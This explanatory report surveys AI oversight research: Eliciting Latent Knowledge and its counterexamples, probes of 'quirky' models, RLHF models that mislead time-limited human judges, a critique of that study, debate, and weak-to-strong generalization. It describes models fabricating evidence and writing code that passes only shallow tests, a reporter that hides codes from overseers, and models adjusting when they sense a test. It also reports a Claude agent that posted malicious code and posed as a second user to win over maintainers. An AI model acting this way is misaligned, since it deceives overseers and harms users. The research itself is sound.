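The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's variables. To say where the diamond is, it searches the points until it finds the diamond, then checks whether that point is inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor's net and calculates what a person who saw them would believe.

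### An easy scene and a hard one

Suppose, for example, that people think 10% of action sequences of a certain kind end in theft, and that thieves fake the camera picture in 1% of thefts. Out of 1,000 such cases, they expect the camera to show the diamond in 900 where it is safe and in one where it is gone. Someone who sees the diamond on the screen is therefore 900/901, or 99.9%, sure that it is there.

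| | Easy scene | Hard scene |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A thief takes the diamond in full view | A thief puts up a screen, then takes the diamond |
| What the camera shows | An empty pedestal | The diamond |
| Human simulator's probability that the diamond is there | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Direct translator's probability that the diamond is there | 0.1% | 1% |
| In the training data? | Yes | No |

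A common loss for yes-or-no questions is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the labelled answer. In the easy scene the label is "no". Both reporters give it 99.9%, so both have a loss of 0.001. Their losses also match in every other scene that people judge correctly and confidently. The reporters give opposite answers in the hard scene, but that scene isn't in the training data, so the disagreement doesn't affect either reporter's loss.

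If training produces the human simulator, the owner is no better off. The search will still favour plans that hide a theft well, because they will pass the reporter's check.

### Why labelling mistakes favour the simulator

Suppose a set of 10,000 examples includes one hard scene, which people wrongly label "yes" because they see the diamond. The direct translator gives "yes" a probability of 1%, so its loss on that example is 4.6. The human simulator's loss is its usual 0.001. The translator's average loss over the whole set rises to about 0.0015, while the simulator's stays at 0.001. The human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces people's mistake.

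The simulator gains an advantage only from mistakes that people make because of what they see and believe. When a slip is random, such as a tired labeller pressing the wrong key on an easy scene, both reporters lose 6.9.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce such mistakes. Developers could penalise only answers that people are sure are wrong, train an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, or find and recheck the few examples that push training hardest towards the simulator. If training needs only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. The researchers consider labelling mistakes more manageable than the main problem, which is that even perfect labels don't favour the direct translator.

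### Builder and breaker

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training method. A breaker describes a possible world in which the method produces a bad reporter, including how the predictor works in that world. The builder can argue that this description is inconsistent or implausible. If that fails, the builder has to propose a better method.

The breaker has to find a clear failure. The question must be about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the answer must be plainly wrong. The predictor must also represent the right answer. The researchers have no formal definition of what it means to represent an answer, but they give signs of it. In the hard scene, some feature of the predictor's calculation reliably correlates with the theft, and the predictor gets the video right because of that feature.

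### Labels from better-informed people

The builder's next idea is to have a trusted person, the operator, run the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the scene. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the diamond as gone, so a reporter that imitates the observer is now wrong and the direct translator is right.

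The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons in the same human terms, but more thoroughly. It checks all 100 weaknesses, finds number 9 and matches the operator's label. Later, a powerful AI system uses an attack that no person has the concepts to describe, such as a physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The reporter misses this attack, although its answers matched every label in training.

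AI assistants could help people to learn the missing science and label those attacks too. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that developers can train such assistants to be honest. But training a network to predict may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science. A network that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts its shape. The researchers want a method that takes little more computation than training the AI system without a reporter, so even well-assisted people might understand less than the predictor represents, and a reporter that imitated them would again fit every label.

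The builder can go further and search automatically for the changes to people's model of the world that would let them predict the videos best. But the best model may not contain a variable for "diamond". If someone gave us the code of a program that simulates our universe, we could use it to predict what a camera will show, but we would still face the same translation problem of working out which of its numbers represent a diamond.

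Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is a network that answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody records sunshine, so the developers' feedback on answers about sunshine can't depend directly on whether the sun shone. Friedl and colleagues call a network robustly capable if it gets the best possible training score under every change in the probabilities of its environment. A network that imitates the developers' evaluation can meet this standard, just as an honest one can. A training method that selects only for robust capability may therefore produce the imitator, even if all the feedback was correct.

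The theorem rules out certainty but doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It applies only to methods that depend on the network's behaviour, not to those based on how the network produces its answers.

### Penalties on how the reporter works

Christiano and colleagues try several such methods. Each adds to the loss a penalty, or regulariser, that they hope will be larger for the human simulator. When both reporters fit the labels equally well, even a slightly larger penalty on the simulator is enough to make training favour the other reporter.

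**Complexity.** The human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the translator. But the dictionary gets longer the more those concepts differ. The researchers illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows fixed rules. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead.

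People living in this world would see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they would think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks individual cells. The direct translator must contain the exact cell pattern of each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The simulator needs only people's rules for how objects behave, and the length of those rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler, so the penalty selects it.

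A penalty on computing time should count against the human simulator, because it has to do its own reasoning, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed about the vault. However, the reasoning that people need for the training scenes may be fairly easy. In that case, simulating it takes a fixed amount of time, while translation takes longer as the predictor grows. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables, finding the diamond among them may take longer than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty than about one on complexity, because training scenes that required harder reasoning might give the translator the advantage.

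The predictor works out the video last, and the diamond's location should be available earlier, so developers could penalise a reporter for using anything calculated that late. The breaker imagines a thief who first fakes the camera picture and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. At that point the predictor has worked out that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter can save computation by saying "safe" as soon as either the diamond is certain to be safe or people are certain to believe it is.

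**Dependence on one predictor.** A dictionary for one predictor gives nonsense with another, but the human simulator works with any predictor that outputs a video. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator can escape the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and outputting nonsense if it isn't. This check is easy if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation based on a few physical laws would.

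Another approach is to check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across scenes. Suppose two scenes are nearly identical, but the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene looks suspicious. Checks across many scenes could force a dishonest reporter to keep a complicated set of false answers consistent, and telling the truth might take less computation. The breaker responds with a reporter that calculates which answers will pass the checks that people can make. The difficulty of that calculation depends mainly on the people, not on the size of the predictor, so for a large enough predictor it might be easier than translation. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and consistency checks remain one of their more promising ideas.

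### The 2022 prizes

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, out of 197 proposals, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to get past the counterexamples the Center had already listed, but not new ones. The Center published counterexamples to families of proposals that covered about 90% of the entries.

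One winner suggested penalising sudden changes in the reporter's answers. A thief might put up the screen in one second, then try again in half a second, then in a quarter. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't catch it. What happens in the vault is almost the same as on the ninth attempt, and the direct translator's answers barely change, but the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe".

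To use this, developers need to know when two situations are close, and the natural measure is how similar the predictor's internal states are. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as something like a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" would then change its state slightly but the situation enormously, and the direct translator would be the one whose answers jump suddenly.

Other proposals met different counterexamples.

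| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary more with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses the state to pick at random among the worlds that fit the video |
| Reward answers that help another AI system with a task | The reporter hides a code in details nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon |
| Train reporters for a series of ever stronger predictors, changing each one as little as possible | A predictor starts using a completely new way of predicting, and adding a human simulator for it is the smallest change |
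| Let the predictor hand some of its work to a model of human reasoning | The reporter describes a fictional world designed to make that model do useful calculations |
| Train many reporters and keep those that agree | Human simulators agree with each other too |

Some of these counterexamples need stronger assumptions than the original one. For example, the Center first objected to the proposal about helping another AI system by pointing out that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Several entrants had ruled this out by limiting the possible answers. The reporter then has to hide the information in a consistent but false account of the world, which the Center acknowledged might not always be feasible. The prizes therefore made the bad reporter's task harder but did not produce a method that works in every case.

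### The simulator doesn't need a motive

The argument does not require a "human simulator" to try to please people, though the name suggests it. Even if the labels were perfect and the network had somehow learned to aim for correct answers, it could still fail in the hard scene. It might work out its answers from the video, using reasoning about as good as a person's, because this was easier to learn than reading the predictor's internal state. It would then answer "safe" because it had no better way to determine whether the diamond was safe.

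Many reporters could fail like this without copying people exactly. They might use other concepts and do slightly better on some questions, but training on questions that people can answer does little to make them learn much more than those questions require. The predictor had to learn more because it was trained on videos, which don't depend on what people understand. Avoiding this failure therefore depends on the reporter using the predictor's knowledge, and strengthening a network's tendency to be honest wouldn't be enough.

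This objection is right about the central case, in which the labels are perfect. But when people make mistakes, a network that predicts their answers fits the data better than one that merely reasons like a careful person, so the reporter's learned goal also matters.

### Cheap ways to make an answer true

Another objection is that even a genuine translator could match human words with the wrong parts of the predictor's state. Whether "the diamond is on the pedestal" comes out true depends on which part is matched with "diamond". A large predictor allows an enormous number of possible matches, and training favours any that make people's answers true.

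Suppose developers have labelled 1,000 scenes, and the predictor's state includes at least 1,000 numbers that are linearly independent across those scenes, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Some weighted sum of these numbers will then reproduce any set of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, even a completely false one. More labels and a penalty on complexity would eliminate most ways of translating the state into answers that fit the labels by chance, but they might not eliminate a procedure that starts with the answer a person would expect and then finds an interpretation of the state that makes it true.

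People who raise this objection want developers to find the intended dictionary by studying the predictor directly. Specialists could work out what individual parts of the predictor represent and follow each concept from where it first appears in training. Developers would then train the reporter on the specialists' findings, so the reporter would be only as good as the specialists' methods.

The objection also clarifies the goal, which is to tell the owner what the predictor represents, even if that is false. If the predictor represents a good fake as the diamond, a perfect translator will report that the diamond is there.

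### Why study the worst case?

Each counterexample shows that training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually does. Christiano and colleagues accept this and find it plausible that a reporter trained only on easy scenes would answer honestly about hard ones, because the predictor must already represent what is happening and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer.

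Their main reason for studying the worst case is that a method that works for AI systems of human ability might fail soon after systems pass that level. If progress were fast, developers might get no clear warning and have no time to find another method. Studying the worst case also lets the researchers test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and study problems that current models are too weak to show. Models have become far stronger since they wrote this in 2021, so the last reason is now somewhat weaker.

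People who expect honesty to generalise point out that translation is unusually uniform. The same rule, to report what the predictor represents, is right for every question, whereas no single rule of this kind produces good decisions. Each consistency check also rules out more wrong ways to answer. Sceptics reply that a network could be accurate on most questions and wrong on some, and that many such networks would pass the checks. They suggest a test in which people who don't speak French supervise a model's answers about French texts, and French speakers then check how honest the model is where its supervisors couldn't tell.

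### Models that give Bob the wrong answers

A related question is whether a simple tool can find the correct answer inside a language model that outputs a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 models. They trained each one to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For addition problems, the mistake was to label a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high, such as 25 + 31 = 66.

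The researchers then trained probes using only easy questions from Alice's prompts. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether a statement is true. A probe could fit the easy questions by finding either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give, because the two are always the same for Alice. They differ for Bob, so testing the probe on his hard questions shows which one it has learned. This is a small version of the choice between the two reporters.

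Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by how often they ranked a true statement above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. On Bob's hard questions, a probe trained on his wrong answers scored 0.53, and the best kind of probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79. A probe trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best kind of probe trained on easy questions therefore closed about 75% of the gap between the other two, and 89% when the test questions were no harder than its training questions. On hard questions, it closed 92% of the gap for the sentiment of reviews, but only 40% for science questions.

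The probes worked best in the middle layers of the models. In later layers, some of them followed the model's output instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues avoided most of this by choosing the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on familiar questions as the probe at the best layer. This method requires no labels for Bob's prompts.

They also tested probes that learn mainly from consistency. One of these, contrast-consistent search, looks for a score that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. It recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, including the hard ones it was designed to learn from without labels. In this experiment, consistency did not make up for a lack of reliable labels.

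Another tool measured how unusual the models' internal activity was, without identifying the right answer. The researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions. At best, it ranked one of Bob's hard questions as more unusual than one of Alice's in 95% of comparisons. It did worse on subjects in which the models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it was detecting more than Bob's name.

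These results are encouraging because nothing in the probes' training data ruled out copying the model's output. But the set-up was favourable. The researchers had trained each model to give correct answers to the same kind of question, and the correct answer was almost as easy to read from its activity in Bob's prompts as in Alice's. They had also trained only a small added set of weights in each model. When they retrained all the weights, the best probe's share of the gap on hard questions fell from 76% to 69%, in a comparison that left out the largest model. Bob's mistakes also came from simple rules, not from a simulation of what people believe, and the questions used ordinary human concepts. The experiment therefore didn't test the breaker's main case, a predictor whose concepts are very different from ours.

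### Asking for a better judge than any in training

Several prize contest entrants suggested training a network to imitate a series of increasingly careful judges, then asking it to imitate an even more careful one. The Center objected that the network might learn to imitate one very good judge who can still be fooled. Telling the network the quality of each example's judge would prevent this, but the network might then learn how the developers produced labels at each level of quality. It would have no reliable basis for producing labels of a quality the developers could never have reached.

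*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the idea. A language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting it, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Each prompt stated the judge's suggestibility, which determined s. The researchers then gave the model prompts describing a judge who wasn't suggestible at all, which it had never seen in training.

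| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the judge | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages for correct descriptions combine six runs in which the model learned to respond strongly to the description with three in which it went on agreeing with users as before. The final test also went only modestly beyond the training data. Rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it whenever s was below 1, which was half of the training range, so the model had seen descriptions of judges who rewarded the truth and had to extend the pattern.

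In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When they asked for unbiased writing, an AI judge rated 64.8% of the model's article pairs as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model, which hadn't been trained on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%. The labels prevented some of the harm from the slanted articles, but the model still scored lower than it had before the training.

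### Research after the prizes

Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The contest that followed produced better counterexamples but no solution, and Friedl and colleagues still treated the problem as open in 2026. Their theorem supports the 2021 report's view that feedback on answers isn't enough and that a solution has to use something about the network's inner workings.

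The Center's research has moved in that direction. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes the Center as working on a systematic way to explain neural networks in terms of the calculations they perform.

Reading a current language model's internal activity isn't always the best way to find its hidden knowledge. MATS also lists a benchmark on getting secrets out of language models, where the most effective methods write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model complete it. Tools that read internal activity helped too, but less. These completion methods depend on the model being able to put the secret into words people understand, which a predictor with no concept of a diamond might not be able to do.

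## Judges with three to ten minutes: an experiment on persuasive wrong answers

The simulated robot hand fooled people who had a few seconds to judge it from a single camera view. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people several minutes to judge language models' answers, and let some of them run the programs they were judging. Once the models had been trained with RLHF, people approved their answers more often and were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the answers were hardly more accurate. Other researchers later found serious faults in how some of the models were trained.

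### Correctness, approval and the training score

Every answer in the experiment has three scores. R*, the target quantity, is whether the answer is correct. R_human, the human report, is the verdict of a person with limited time. R_train, the imitator's output, is the score used in training, which comes from an automatic stand-in for that person.

Reward model overoptimisation often produces answers that people can easily reject, such as an unreadable summary. Wen and colleagues looked for answers that also raise R_human, a case of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. The model never receives R_human during training, so it can raise R_human only if what it learns from the stand-in reward also works on real people.

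### Reading and programming

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Groups of three to five people with no time limit had decided on the correct answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it.

The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of difficult coding exercises. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

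The models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, had 7 billion weights each, which was small even in 2024. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate good answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise R_train. For reading they tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

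The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a stand-in by hand. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The stand-in therefore gave a program 1 point if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

Thirty-five native English speakers judged the reading answers. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and no judge knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

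### What happened to the judges

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase can't come from the model failing different questions.

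In the first column, people ended up judging answers less accurately than chance. They may also have become more suspicious of correct answers. If about half the answers were correct both times, the changes in approval and in wrong verdicts imply that people rejected correct answers about 10 percentage points more often. In that case, RLHF may have done more than make every answer sound better.

The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators in the three set-ups, so a few gullible people don't explain the results. People spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the results either. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on R*. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

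### How the wrong answers became more convincing

On the reading task, models made up evidence both before and after RLHF. Before, it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. Afterwards it was more plausible, and one evaluator cited invented statistics as a reason to agree. The arguments also became more consistent. An earlier argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which revealed the mistake, while later ones defended a single option and contained subtler errors about cause and effect. Some quoted real passages selectively, so checking the quotation didn't help much.

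The incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. People who couldn't follow the code relied on testing it, and the programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one example, only the program written after RLHF passed all the evaluator's tests, but it passed just 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program. The later programs also contained fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

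None of this requires an intention to deceive. In a December 2026 post, Alex Meinke distinguishes reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would score well and acts on it. People often confuse the two. Wen and colleagues' results are evidence of reward-hacking but provide little evidence about reward-seeking.

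Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the incorrect programs with a probe of the model's internal activity. Such probes had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the programs written after RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing. Probes had succeeded on the models that gave Bob wrong answers, but those models had also learned to give the right answers. A 7-billion-weight model that writes a faulty program may not represent the fault at all.

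### How well the stand-in matched people

The programming task allows a rough comparison of imitation error and report error. The two-test score correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59. Two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, but verdicts correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49.

Noise in individual verdicts lowers all three figures. If evaluators' verdicts vary independently around a shared opinion, each evaluator's correlation with that opinion is √0.63, or about 0.79. Dividing the other two figures by 0.79 gives the shared opinion a correlation of about 0.74 with the two-test score and about 0.62 with correctness. Even a perfect imitator of the shared opinion would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.62 with correctness.

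With the same ten minutes and the same tools, people misjudged 31.3% of the original model's programs and 45.7% of the trained model's. So a developer who measures how reliable people are before training a model can't assume they will be as reliable afterwards.

However, nobody trained a network to imitate people in this part of the experiment. It shows what happens when a model learns to pass a shallow check that resembles the ones people make, but it doesn't test whether a reward model trained on thousands of real code reviews would reward the same tricks.

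### Did the models have the information they needed?

The reading results are more doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code, at first to build on it, and noticed that models trained with it gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, and in 86–88% of cases it judged that they didn't. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. Because the model usually lacked the information to find the right answer and wasn't rewarded for finding it, it could improve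 its score only by making its arguments more plausible.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer model, Llama 3.1. They showed the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, accuracy had stayed around 50%.

They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but one of their own results doesn't fit this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The choice of model or the prompts must have mattered too, which makes the original result look even more fragile.

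Withholding the passage from a reward model is partly defensible, because a person with three minutes can't read 5,000 tokens carefully. Wen also told Chandna and colleagues that judges in an earlier debate experiment hadn't seen the whole story. But those judges had other help, and developers would normally give a reward model the text it needs.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three set-ups. The evaluators in the original study did have the passages, and the trained answers misled them. The re-examination undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such answers, but not the finding that people accept them. It also leaves open whether the remaining 28% of wrong answers in the corrected version were more convincing than before, since a model can become more accurate overall while its mistakes become harder to spot.

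The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and its limit of 384 tokens per program may have encouraged dense, unreadable solutions. Most of the descriptions were complete, though, so the programming result is the stronger of the two.

### Would more time help?

Three minutes is little time to check a long passage, so people might do better with more. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

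The participants got 74% right, while accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%. A group that also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check got 73%. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

In another experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 freely about four questions, one of which it had answered wrongly beforehand. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, again below the model's own 75%. On the question the model had got wrong, 72 people ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that catching contradictions won't work on a model whose mistakes are consistent. Wen and colleagues saw greater consistency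 after RLHF.

An earlier, more encouraging experiment found that people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found that people did worse on factual questions if they talked to the model for longer. A likely explanation is that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This improves on the model's score only as long as people can correctly answer questions that the model gets wrong.

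The questions were hard for non-experts, and the models hadn't been rewarded in training for fooling anyone. If they had been, the judges might have done worse.

### Which kinds of help work

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind got better results by changing what the AI showed people. They had people check 1,918 sentences from answers by the Gemini model. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI system that searched the web and gave a verdict was right 87.7%.

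The AI was much less reliable when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing people the web pages and quotations the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

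Also showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict was less useful. They did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and worse on those it had got wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. With the evidence alone, their accuracy on sentences the AI had judged correctly rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. On those it had got wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance.

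With practice, people's accuracy when working alone rose to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. The correct labels came from careful human raters, so the experiment covers only mistakes that careful people can find.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* measures the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In this 2026 experiment, that share was highest when people saw an explanation arguing that the AI's answer was right, and lowest when they saw points for and against it. Recchia and colleagues likewise found that arguments for both options helped people when the model was wrong, though not overall. But when Jain and colleagues showed people two opposing AI assessments, people were neither misled by the wrong ones nor helped by the right ones, perhaps because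 they ignored both.

### Debate and stronger persuaders

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In earlier experiments with QuALITY, the judge could not see the passage but the debaters could quote from it. Debate sometimes worked better than a single adviser because it brought out evidence the judge lacked. The gains in earlier work on mathematics and coding were smaller. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate also helps weaker judges in areas where a program or a known answer can settle who is right.

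Developers who use weaker models as judges because people are slow and expensive may lose some of the benefit of debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 either correct or mistaken beliefs before they judged debates. Debate pushed each copy further towards what it already believed. When the debate stayed on the same subtopic, judges with correct beliefs gained about 2 points of accuracy and judges with mistaken beliefs lost about 5.

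Research on larger models has mostly measured how persuasive they are when told to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid people at steering quiz takers towards both right and wrong answers. Most quiz takers still avoided the wrong answers it argued for.

Arguments for false positions may also contain false statements that a judge could check. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI persuaders made more false and misleading statements when researchers assigned them a false position, and used more mathematics and general principles when the position was true. Across human and AI persuaders, only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones. A judge who could check every statement would therefore find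 a false one in nearly all the misleading conversations. But checking takes time, and a model trained against such a judge might learn to mislead with true statements.

### Christiano's warning and the case against it

Paul Christiano, who led the early RLHF work with the simulated robot hand, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in Forbes Australia, reports that Christiano sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, called RLHF a temporary band-aid because it rewards a model for scoring highly, not for helping people.

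Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a website for sharing software. When the project maintainers checking the code stood in its way, it posed as a user under a second identity to persuade them that the code was reasonable. A single incident can't show how often this happens or whether RLHF caused it. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano also said that models can notice when someone is testing them and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants.

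Others expect AI capable of taking over the world to arrive much later. A guest interviewed by Robert Wiblin gave a median date of 2038, while accepting that it could come within nine months. This disagreement about timing doesn't affect Christiano's criticism of RLHF.

The corrected reading experiment is a better reply to the criticism itself. Once the reward model could see the passage, training for a high score also made the answers more accurate. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They doubt we can learn much from the experiment about how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with paid annotators.

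Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Meinke gives an example of why better graders might not be enough. A model identifies a way to cheat on a programming task by writing code that only passes the tests, but it predicts that a grader would probably catch this, so it solves the task properly. Its behaviour is what the developers wanted, but it might cheat on a task where it predicts that the grader would miss it.

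## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

A network doesn't always copy the mistakes in its labels. In the chess experiment, training averaged out the blunders of weak players. A large pretrained model might do even better if it already represents the right answers, because the labels would then only have to show it which question people want answered. OpenAI researchers tested this idea in 2023, using labels from weak models in place of labels from people.

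### A weak model in place of a person

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what happens when people train models far more capable than themselves. They had no such models, so they made a small model the supervisor and a large one the student. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small pretrained model on correct labels for half of a dataset, then have it label the other half.
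2. Train a large pretrained model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The small model's labels play the part of human reports. Since the researchers also have the correct labels, they can measure whether the student follows the reports or the truth. They express this as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

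PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A student that copied every label, right or wrong, would also get 60% and have a PGR of 0. A student that did worse than its supervisor would have a negative PGR. A student with a PGR of 1 would match the ceiling, so it would still get 10% wrong.

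Burns and colleagues used models of the same design as GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship at the time. The largest was GPT-4 itself, which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
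| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student are close in size | Falls |
| Choosing the better ChatGPT reply | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Changes little |

The language benchmarks are yes-or-no questions about subjects such as science, ethics and common sense. The students nearly always beat their supervisors, which is surprising because the training rewarded them only for matching the supervisors' labels.

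The results were worst on training a reward model, the task closest to RLHF. The "correct" labels for that task were people's choices between replies, so even a student with a PGR of 1 would only have matched a model trained directly on human judgements. That wouldn't have shown that a student can be more accurate than people.

### What the student could do without the labels

PGR can also count abilities the student already had as gains from the labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tested open models on multiple-choice questions about science and social situations. A model with 1 billion weights supervised one with 13 billion.

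| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small model | 43.1% |
| Large model, no further training | 73.8% |
| Large model, trained on the small model's answers | 74.7% |
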